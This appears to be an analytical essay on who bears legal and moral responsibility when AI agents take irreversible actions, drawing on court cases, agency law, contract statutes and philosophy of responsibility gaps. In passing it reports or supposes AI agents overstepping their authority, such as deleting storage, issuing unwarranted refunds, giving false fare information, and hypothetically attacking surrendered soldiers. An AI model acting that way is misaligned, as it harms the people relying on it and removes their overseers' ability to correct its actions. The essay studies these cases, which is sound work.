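In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), five justices held that inferior officers could not have this unreviewable power, as SCOTUSblog's *Justices Craft Their Own Remedy for Violation of Constitution’s Appointments Clause* (2021) reports. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Rules PTAB Decisions Subject to Discretionary Review by PTO Director* (2021) traces the holding to the Appointments Clause's purpose, which is to preserve political accountability. Voters can blame the President for what the Director does, because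 the President chose him and can remove him. But if the Director can't change a panel's decision, neither he nor the President can fairly be held responsible for it. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the Director's indirect methods made this worse, since a Director who picked the panel to get the result he wanted could then deny responsibility.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. Notice & Comment quotes his remark that these supposed principal officers were about 250 judges "at the bottom of an organizational chart", with at least two levels of authority above them. Thomas thought their low rank was enough to make them inferior officers, but the majority also required that someone of higher rank be able to change their decisions.

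The Court left the judges in their jobs and made the ban on review unenforceable against the Director, who may now rehear a panel's decision but doesn't have to. The standards for a valid patent did not change. When Arthrex asked for a rehearing, the Director's post was vacant, and the official filling in, whom the Senate had not confirmed, refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2022. Arthrex had won the constitutional argument but did not save its patent, though an official who could have changed the panel's decision had now chosen to let it stand.

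An unused power of review therefore had opposite effects in the two cases. In St. Louis it kept the managers' decisions from being the city's, whereas in *Arthrex* it made the President answerable for the judges' decisions. The cases are consistent because the first is about who must pay damages and the second is about whether voters can hold someone responsible for a use of government power. But a company should be wary of using both arguments. If it tells customers that it controls its agent because a manager can overrule the agent, it can't consistently tell them later that the manager's power makes the agent's mistakes someone else's.

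*Arthrex* also applies only to people who hold an office, and an AI agent holds none. If the Patent Office let an agent decide challenges by itself, a court would first have to ask which officer, if any, had made the decision. The Court's remedy was to let the Director rehear a patent case, which works because the panel has changed only a legal status that the Director can change back. It would not work for a payment that nobody can reverse.

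### Adopting an act after it is done

A principal can also ratify an act that someone did in its name without authority, which makes the act the principal's own after the event. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, restated the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under the definition in section 4.01, quoted in the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a ratified act is "given effect as if done by an agent acting with actual authority".

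A principal can ratify in words or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. If a shop's agent orders 500 kettles when the owner has told it to buy only tea, and she reads the order and then sells the kettles, she has ratified the order by selling them. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* gives the example of a principal who accepts money that he has no reason to think came from anywhere but the unauthorised sale.

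The principal must also know what it is adopting. Page writes that a principal who delivers goods under an unauthorised contract doesn't ratify the contract unless he knew of it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. The *Restatement* is a little less strict, since it allows a principal to be bound if it knows that it lacks the facts and goes ahead anyway. The knowledge requirement resembles O'Connor's rule about approving the basis of a decision as well as its result. A manager who clicks "approve" on a list of 400 completed payments may not know enough about any of them to ratify it.

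An owner can ratify an act that can't be undone, because its legal consequences may still be open. Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier's disputed invoice without authority, and the payment can't be recalled by the time the owner hears of it. The shop can still dispute the invoice and sue the supplier to get the money back. If the owner ratifies the payment, she gives up the argument that it was unauthorised. Ratification changes much less if the agent deletes the shop's only copy of its own sales records, because no outsider's rights depend on her approval and it won't bring the records back.

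Conduct is also weaker evidence of consent when an act can't be undone. In *Forman v The Liddesdale* (1900), a shipyard's work on a damaged ship went beyond what the owner's agent had authority to order. The owner took the ship back and sold it, and the shipyard argued that he had ratified the work by keeping the benefit. The Privy Council, then the highest court for the British colonies, disagreed, because the owner couldn't recover his ship without taking the repairs too. Keeping a benefit doesn't show consent if there was no way to refuse it. Likewise, a company doesn't approve an irreversible transfer by saying nothing about it. How it handles the next transfer is better evidence. If it knows that its agent pays disputed invoices and doesn't change the agent's permissions, suppliers may reasonably conclude that it allows such payments.

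Ratification fits AI agents badly in one respect, because a principal can ratify only what someone did as its agent or while claiming to be its agent. In the case that the American Law Institute describes, a marketing company had sent an unlawful text message, and the court held that a defendant couldn't ratify the message if the sender neither was its agent nor claimed to be. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, the shop owner doesn't need to ratify her software's order for kettles, because the order was hers from the start.

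### Contracts that no person read

American contract law can already bind people to agreements their programs made without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, calls a program that acts without an individual's review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. So a buyer can't escape a contract merely by showing that no person on her side had read it. The act's official commentary explains that the program is a tool, and that its user is generally responsible for the results.

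UETA gives more protection to people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a woman means to order 10 kettles from a website but types 100, and the site charges her without first showing her the order. Under section 10, she can avoid the effect of the mistake because the seller's system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. To do so, she must tell the seller promptly once she finds out, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't exclude this right in its terms of sale, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a page that asks her to confirm the quantity.

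Section 10 thus lets a person reverse an error when there was no checkpoint to catch it, which gives sellers a reason to provide one. But the right covers only an error "made by the individual". If the woman asks for 10 kettles and her own AI shopping agent orders 100, the error seems to be the agent's, and she would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder to satisfy. A company whose selling agent misprices a kettle can't use this right either. The drafters were thinking of a person at a keyboard dealing directly with a machine, so the section fits poorly when people send an agent to shop for them.

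UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which leaves a court to work out when a machine's output is someone's act. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, is more direct. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't, its actions are attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, whether or not that person reviewed them or could have reversed them.

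That rule could be harsh on its own, but Article 8 limits it where the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew this or should have known. If a shop's agent sells a $2,000 laptop for $3 to a customer who has spent an hour tricking it, the sale is still the shop's act, but the customer can't rely on it. If the agent sells the laptop for $1,700, the customer may have no reason to suspect a mistake, in which case the shop is bound by the price.

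The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it, and its attribution rule concerns the parties to a contract. That rule doesn't determine whether the shop can recover its loss from the company that built the agent, or who pays if the agent harms a stranger.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and a large amount of interest, and he had asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 if he paid by 30 January 2015. The letter described this sum as including the interest. He paid on time. In May 2016 the office told him that it would waive only part of the interest and that he still owed the rest.

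According to Primerus, the officer who dealt with the request had entered information into a "template bulk issue letter" and had not read the finished letter before it went out. He couldn't explain how the words about interest got into it, and he said he had not yet decided anything.

Pintarich argued that the letter was the decision. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, he claimed that the office had already used its power to waive the interest, so it could not decide differently in 2016. If he was right, the rules made the letter final, even for the officials who sent it. The trial judge ruled against him because neither the letter nor its background showed that an authorised officer had deliberated about the waiver.

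He lost again, by two judges to one, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that the letter was an outward act with no conclusion behind it. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success. *Computer generated letters and the law uncertainty following ATO decision* (Australian Lawyers Alliance, 2019) warns lawyers that a client can't safely assume such a letter states the tax office's decision.

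Justice Kerr dissented. He thought officials should not normally be able to disown something that looks like a decision by saying they had something else in mind. He wrote that complex decisions can now happen without any human mental process, so the legal idea of a decision has to change. A QUT commentary on the case takes up this point and warns that existing doctrines so far give people little protection against computer-generated errors.

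The majority's rule gives an office an odd incentive not to read its letters before sending them, because it is bound by the letters it reads but can say later that it never made up its mind about the others. But under Kerr's approach, a mistake in a template could give away public money that no authorised person had chosen to give up. His view is more convincing where an office has deliberately put a system in charge of deciding. The tax office hadn't done that. Its software only assembled a letter, and neither a person nor a machine had weighed whether Pintarich deserved a waiver. If an AI agent had assessed his application and granted it, the tax office would find it harder to argue that the letter was just a misprint.

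Legislatures can solve the problem by statute. Australia's social security law, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the responsible official's decision, but *Pintarich* didn't depend on such a provision.

Unlike the tax office, the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lost. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Nobody at the airline had decided to offer those terms, just as nobody at the tax office had decided to waive the interest. But the customer claimed that the airline had carelessly misled him, which doesn't require a decision, whereas Pintarich had to show that an official had exercised a legal power. Whether lack of review excuses an organisation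 may therefore depend on what the injured person has to prove.

### Agency law without a human agent

Legal scholars disagree about how far the law on human agents can help with AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify problems. He imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, and whether it may hand part of the job to someone else. Lawyers have long asked such questions about brokers and employees. An employer can motivate a person with pay, watch what she does, and sue her if she cheats, but Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that acts at superhuman speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

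Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it's a mistake to apply the rules for human agents directly to software. They use agency law to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look to engineers for ways to prevent them. For example, a payment service's API can reject an improper charge, so it doesn't have to rely on deterrence as a company does when it gives an employee a card. They also want developers to train agents in something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, and to have agents explain their actions so that users can tell when and how to reverse them.

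Desai and Riedl are also more hopeful than Kolt about monitoring, because a company can log everything its software does more easily than it can follow an employee around. But a log of an irreversible act comes too late to stop it. The delay that Railway added to deletions after the PocketOS incident is a better example of an engineering remedy.

The analogy with human agents is weakest when an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose a purchasing clerk orders $50,000 of timber that her employer never wanted. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the employer is bound if it led the seller to believe that she could place such orders. Otherwise, the seller can usually sue the clerk for claiming an authority she lacked. If an AI agent places the same order and the employer isn't bound, the seller has no clerk to sue. It might sue the agent's developer, but the developer made no promise to the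 seller about what the agent was allowed to buy.

This is a good reason to prefer the Model Law's default, which attributes the order to whoever used the system. The employer chose the agent and could have limited its spending, and the seller could do neither. That reasoning is about who should bear a loss. Under it, the employer may have to pay even after taking every sensible precaution, so it doesn't show that the employer deserves blame.

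## Who is morally responsible when no one could have reversed the agent's act?

A court can make a company pay for its agent's mistake even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Blame is harder to assign, especially when no person saw the mistake before it took effect or could undo it afterwards.

Suppose a woman runs an online marketplace where independent craftspeople sell furniture. An AI agent handles refunds, which come out of the seller's account, and she has told it to require proof of damage. A customer writes that his $4,000 dining table arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph of the cardboard box it came in. The agent accepts this as proof and refunds the full price. The table is fine, and the "crack" was a strip of packing film. By the time anyone finds out, the customer has moved abroad with the table and the money and no longer answers emails, and the carpenter who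 made the table has lost $4,000.

The marketplace could have set up refunds in any of these ways:

- A refund waits until a manager approves it.
- A refund goes out after 24 hours unless the manager cancels it.
- A refund settles immediately, and nobody at the marketplace can recall it.

In each case the agent has the same instruction, looks at the same photograph and makes the same mistake. Its decision is final only if the refund settles immediately.

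### The manager who let it stand

With the 24-hour hold, the manager might open the refund, see that the photograph shows only a box, and realise that the agent should have refused. He could cancel the refund with one click, but it is Friday afternoon and he doesn't bother. The carpenter can fairly blame him, because he knew about the mistake, could easily have corrected it, and had the job of doing so.

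If refunds settle immediately, the manager hears about this one only after the money has gone. He could do nothing about it, so he hasn't let it stand. One might conclude that a hold for review makes the refund partly the manager's act, and that he otherwise has no part in it.

That argument depends on what the manager knew as well as what he could do. If he never opened the list of pending refunds, the carpenter can blame him for not looking, a lesser fault than seeing the mistake and ignoring it. If he was in hospital that day, he isn't to blame. An engineer with access to the payment system may also have been able to cancel the refund, but few people would blame her if refunds weren't her job. So the power to cancel doesn't by itself make someone responsible for every bad refund.

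Even when the manager shares the blame, the refund may be just as much the agent's own act. Suppose a junior doctor prescribes ten times the correct dose. On weekdays a senior doctor reviews prescriptions and could change this one, but nobody reviews them at weekends. The prescription is the junior doctor's own decision in either case. If the senior doctor notices the dose and says nothing, she is also to blame, but the junior doctor is no less to blame.

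A reviewer who ignores a mistake becomes responsible alongside whoever made it. This is a convincing objection to the idea that holding a refund for review changes whose act it is. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper about supervising AI agents, that responsibility is "not a pie". One person's share doesn't shrink because someone else is also responsible.

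Approval beforehand is a harder case, because the refund can't go out until the manager clicks, so he authorises the payment rather than just failing to stop it. If he looked at the photograph himself, it seems natural to say that the agent recommended the refund and he decided on it. But he may have seen only the agent's summary, "customer supplied photo of damage". *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) raises this problem about fighter pilots whose computers label nearby objects as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he relies on the computer's labels, and if one is wrong, someone other than the pilot may be responsible for it. Similarly, the manager's click may make the payment his decision without making him responsible for the misreading of the photograph.

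The comparison with doctors also overlooks whether the agent left to decide can be held responsible. The junior doctor can still answer for the dose after the consultant goes home, but when the marketplace drops its hold, the refund is left to software, which may not be able to answer for anything. Dropping the hold doesn't change who made the mistake, but it may remove the only person close to it who could be responsible.

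### The choice to do without review

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call it tracing when they follow responsibility back from a moment when someone had no control to an earlier moment when he had it. The owner of the marketplace couldn't stop the refund once the agent had sent it, but she had chosen to let refunds settle immediately.

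How much blame she deserves for that choice depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. If she switched off a free 24-hour hold because customers disliked waiting, even though the agent had already twice accepted photographs of boxes, she was gambling with her sellers' money. A more careful owner might have tested the agent on a thousand old claims and found only a few small errors, kept a hold on refunds above $5,000, and explained all this to sellers before they joined. That owner's arrangement might be reasonable even though it let a $4,000 mistake through.

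The careless owner and the careful one have to explain the same loss, but only the careless one chose badly. Another owner might switch off her hold just as carelessly and be lucky enough never to meet a customer who photographs a box, but that wouldn't make her choice any better. So judging an arrangement is different from judging its outcome.

Baum and colleagues think that even a careful principal must answer for the outcome. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, and it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Checking every message would have defeated the purpose of having the agent. They still consider her *answerable*, meaning that the people she was supposed to protect are entitled to ask for her reasons. She may reply that her instructions were adequate, or admit that they weren't but offer an excuse, such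 as that she couldn't reasonably have known about the gap. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to such views because he thinks people can't answer for a harm if they had no opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply with a distinction from Kiener's earlier work. A person who can't prevent a harm when it happens may still have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The marketplace owner couldn't have caught this refund, but on this view she is answerable for it because she could have guarded against wrongful refunds in general.

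The reply succeeds partly because she has to do so little to be answerable. If she took every reasonable precaution, she owes the carpenter an explanation, but he probably wants his money back. She could compensate him from her own pocket, but Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. They also limit their account to a single person supervising agents, and say it needs further work before it covers institutional principals. It therefore fits a marketplace run by one woman better than a bank.

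Their account still allows a distinction between the arrangement and the outcome. The owner has to answer for the refund because the carpenter wants it explained, but if she deserves blame, it is for choosing the arrangement.

#### Developers and payment companies

Other people made earlier choices too. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses candles to explain how people usually divide responsibility between a device's user and its manufacturer. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that. The manufacturer gives the user control over a device, and therefore responsibility for it, by telling her what it will do.

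If the developer of the refund agent advertised that it could reliably recognise damaged furniture, the developer is responsible for the agent's mistake with the box, much as a manufacturer is responsible for a candle that explodes. If the developer warned that the agent often misreads photographs, the owner took the risk by using it anyway. Sparrow similarly argues that weapons manufacturers are no longer responsible for a limitation once they have made it clear to the buyer. But a warning has to give the user enough information to guard against the mistake. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation.

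The payment company bears little responsibility if it offered a hold and the owner declined it. If the company promised 24 hours to cancel in its documentation but its software allowed none, the owner made a reasonable choice based on false information. Crane was in a somewhat similar position at PocketOS, since he says he didn't know his token could delete storage.

A developer usually doesn't know whether a particular customer has a hold. It can answer for how often its model mistakes a box for a broken table, but the owner decides how much harm each mistake can do. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable when the principal gave reasonable instructions and the system failed to follow them. They also think people can share responsibility without dividing it, so the owner and the developer may each be fully answerable for the carpenter's loss.

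The carpenter might prefer that one person always be responsible, but that may be hard to arrange without giving one person all the control. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that combine their members' separate judgments, as a hiring committee might when it assesses candidates on several criteria. Such a group can avoid both fragmented responsibility and outcomes that no member is responsible for only if a single member determines the decision. The result doesn't apply directly to a marketplace, which isn't a committee, but the marketplace's owner did give up sole control when she relied on another company's model and another company's payment system.

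### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks the usual division of responsibility fails for machines that learn. In his view, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. He imagines an office building whose elevators adjust their own software to the traffic. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the elevator to be responsible for the delay.

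Matthias considers closing the responsibility gap by having a human expert check each decision and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because its makers designed it for places with no expert available. The marketplace has a weaker excuse, since its manager was available and the owner preferred not to make customers wait. Matthias adds that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. That could well apply to a marketplace with a million $5 refunds a week, but it is harder to believe for a single $4,000 refund.

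Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. He sets this aside as a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But holding the manufacturer responsible for the sale is the tracing argument, and the marketplace owner did have a safer system available.

He also dismisses statistics. He writes that even if 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. This is true for a particular delay, but statistics do help in judging an arrangement. An owner who knows that her agent gets one large refund in 500 wrong knows that some of her sellers will lose money, even if she can't tell which ones.

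Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, without any malfunction or confusion about its orders. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control its choice. The commander would be responsible if the aircraft were merely inaccurate, like artillery, but not if it really chose its own targets. The aircraft can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks respect for enemy soldiers requires that someone be responsible for killing them, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

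Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but aren't mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Most people would severely blame a commander who sent children into battle. Sparrow could agree, but reply that the commander is to blame for using child soldiers rather than for each killing they commit.

But Sparrow's case for excusing the commander also rests on the idea that an autonomous agent's actions are its own, and that this prevents anyone else from being responsible for them. He admits in a footnote that this is an oversimplification. The junior doctor's case shows why, because the wrong prescription is fully her own act, yet the consultant who noticed it and said nothing is also responsible.

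The argument is also less alarming for refunds than for killings. Sparrow needs the premise that someone must be responsible for each death in war, and hardly anyone believes this about every lost $4,000. Matthias himself describes a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it with a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. The marketplace could likewise insure its sellers against bad refunds.

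#### Replies that deny the gap

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that Sparrow's kind of argument rests on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He wants to support the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. He explains that the weapons he has in mind decide at least in the thin sense in which a driverless car "decides" to stop at a red light.

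The marketplace owner could have kept the agent from paying any refunds, or any above $1,000, but she couldn't make it read this photograph correctly. That seems enough control to make her responsible for exposing sellers to large mistakes, though perhaps not for this particular mistake.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) gives a similar reply in defence of holding programmers responsible, arguing that they control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its behaviour in general terms. This reply is most useful against Matthias's example of elevators that keep learning after they are sold. Developers normally stop training a language model before they release it, so an agent built on it doesn't change in that way, though its response to an unusual photograph may still be hard to predict.

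Some philosophers deny the gap because they think the machine does not act alone. It pursues goals that people gave it, and those people supervise it and can change it or switch it off. On this view, the people and the machine act together, and the difficult question is which of the people is most responsible. This reply is weaker where nobody can step in. The marketplace owner can switch the agent off tomorrow, but she could not have stopped this refund once the agent had decided on it.

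Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept this responsibility in advance, like someone signing a blank check. The marketplace owner could likewise promise her sellers that she will answer for whatever the agent does. The carpenter could then complain to her and perhaps collect compensation. But the promise wouldn't make her guilty of anything, because she would only have agreed to bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

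#### Four gaps instead of one

Other philosophers accept that there is a gap but think that it consists of several problems. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists four kinds from this literature, and the marketplace can illustrate them:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm. This may be so if the owner and the developer were both careful.
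- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what happened. The owner may have no idea why the agent accepted a picture of a box.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The marketplace doesn't have this problem, but a benefits office with a similar agent might.
- In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm. Nobody at the marketplace may think it is their job to look for bad refunds.

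A 24-hour hold helps most with active responsibility, because it gives the manager the job of looking for bad refunds and the means to stop them. It does little to help anyone learn why the agent misread the photograph. People might learn that from good records, even if no one could reverse the refund. So an agent whose decisions are final doesn't necessarily create all four gaps, and some may remain after review is restored.

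The same paper describes a "proxy gap", which arises when an AI system acts on a user's behalf but so independently that she knows less about its actions and has less control over them. The owner didn't know about the photograph and couldn't stop the payment. If the agent reported to her every morning, she would know more but have no more control over refunds that had already settled.

Tracing becomes difficult if an agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that no technical obstacle prevents an AI from trading stocks without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. Such an agent could operate for a long time without human oversight, and the paper asks what happens if it causes harm and has no identifiable owner or guardian. Somebody presumably set it up and may well be responsible, but that is little help to its victims if they can't find that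 person or if the person has died.

### Can the agent own the refund?

The agent caused the refund, but that isn't enough to make it morally responsible, since a faulty cash register could also cause a refund. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

On an undemanding view of agency, something acts if it pursues goals in response to its surroundings and follows rules as it does so. The refund agent plausibly meets this description. That is enough to say that the agent broke the rule it was given about proof of damage, but it doesn't make the agent blameworthy.

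On a more demanding view, a responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct. If the carpenter complained, the refund agent could write him a defence or an apology, but as with the PocketOS agent's "confession", a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to the act. To apply this view, we would have to find out whether criticism affects how the agent decides, not just what it writes in reply.

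*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for responsibility, which it calls commitment-bearing agency. Under this standard, a responsible agent must be the author of its choices and stand behind them, which requires free will and thoughts that have meaning of their own. The paper argues that language models can't meet these conditions because they produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a commitment. A cell-by-cell description of a human brain wouldn't include commitments either, so describing the mechanism isn't enough to show that commitments are absent.

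Sparrow's own test is whether we could punish the machine. He thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would make us feel sympathy for the machine and owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Cutting off its access to online chess wouldn't count as punishment. He believes machines will never pass this test but doesn't try to prove it. He also notes that if robot soldiers passed it, that would defeat the purpose of using them, because we would have to care about their deaths as we do about human soldiers' deaths. Similarly, if the refund agent could deserve punishment for its mistakes, the owner might have to worry about whether she was treating it fairly.

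Whether any AI system could suffer is partly a question about consciousness, which nobody has settled. Either way, the owner has to answer for letting the agent spend $4,000 of other people's money unchecked. This is true even if the agent can own its mistake, which would put it in the junior doctor's position.

### Blaming whoever is nearest

People can also assign blame where it isn't deserved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system at that person's expense.

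One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the readings the operators relied on were wrong. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the filter problem that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the only thing that went wrong.

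A rule about who counts as being in charge can have the same effect. Elish discusses the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. People are bad at taking over suddenly, especially when automation has left them out of practice. But if the autopilot has met the standard and the handover still fails, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

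In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, possibly at her phone. She may well deserve some blame, but that doesn't excuse whoever left the car with no other way to brake in an emergency.

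The person nearest to the machine doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became public. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to appear immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her cases show how people assign blame, but not how much each person deserved.

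The marketplace could easily create a moral crumple zone by requiring the manager to approve refunds beforehand. Suppose he has to approve 600 a day and sees only a one-line summary of each. For the carpenter's table, he reads that the customer has sent a photo of the damage. He clicks "approve", and the system records his name. When the carpenter complains, the owner can show him that a person approved the refund, much as an airline can show that the autopilot handed over control on time.

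The manager authorised the payment, but unlike the man who saw the box on a Friday afternoon and let the refund go, he had no reason to doubt the summary and no time to check it. If the owner designed the job that way, the carpenter should direct most of his complaint at her, as he would if refunds settled immediately and there were no manager to blame.

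## When does a reviewer hold the final say, and does review improve decisions?

The manager who clicks "approve" on 600 refunds a day could refuse any of them, so by rule the agent makes none of the final decisions. But in an eight-hour day he has 48 seconds for each refund and sees only a summary, so in practice the agent's reading of the photo determines whether the refund is paid.

A reviewer holds the final say over an agent's decision only if he has the power to change it and learns of it in time to use that power. An auditor who reads the logs the next morning learns too late, while Yue learned in time but couldn't stop her agent from her phone. A reviewer also needs the relevant facts and enough competence to tell a good decision from a bad one.

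Competence differs from the other conditions because an incompetent reviewer can still have the final say. A head umpire with poor eyesight who overrules calls at random would take the final say away from the second-base umpire and make the calls worse. But most people who can't judge a proposal accept it, so the agent's decision is final in practice.

The manager who saw the cardboard box on a Friday afternoon and let the refund go had the final say but used it badly. He needs a reason to do his job. The manager with 600 summaries hardly has the final say, and needs fewer refunds to review or more information. Some reviewers also worry about getting into trouble for disagreeing with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports advice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that reviewers must be confident they won't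 be penalised for overriding the system.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is nominal. OpenAI's AI reviewer approved 99 percent of Codex's requests, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 99 percent of them were fine. The ICO warned in 2019 that the law may treat reviewers' decisions as solely automated if they both routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

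### When is a credit score a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

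A company might try to avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case had found that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, too low a score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

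The CJEU held that calculating the score was a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and so generally couldn't explain it.

The lender was free to ignore the score, so by rule it had the final say. The court looked instead at what lenders usually do, much as Brennan wanted to do with the reviewers in St. Louis. It found that a score can count as a decision even though someone else can depart from it, but it did not find that the score was final. The test doesn't depend on why the lender follows the score. A bank that had checked thousands of scores and found them accurate would be drawing on them just as strongly as a bank that followed them without thinking.

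In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding against Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention". According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

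Uber's defence raises the problem of nominal review. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports a spokesperson's reply that Uber's policies include human reviews. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the authority's position that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and its finding that Uber's did not meet this standard. Uber could presumably have reactivated any of these accounts, but a driver reinstated after a week would still have lost a week's income from Uber.

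### "Meaningful human involvement"

British law now addresses nominal review. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. A company that makes significant decisions this way must tell the people affected about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

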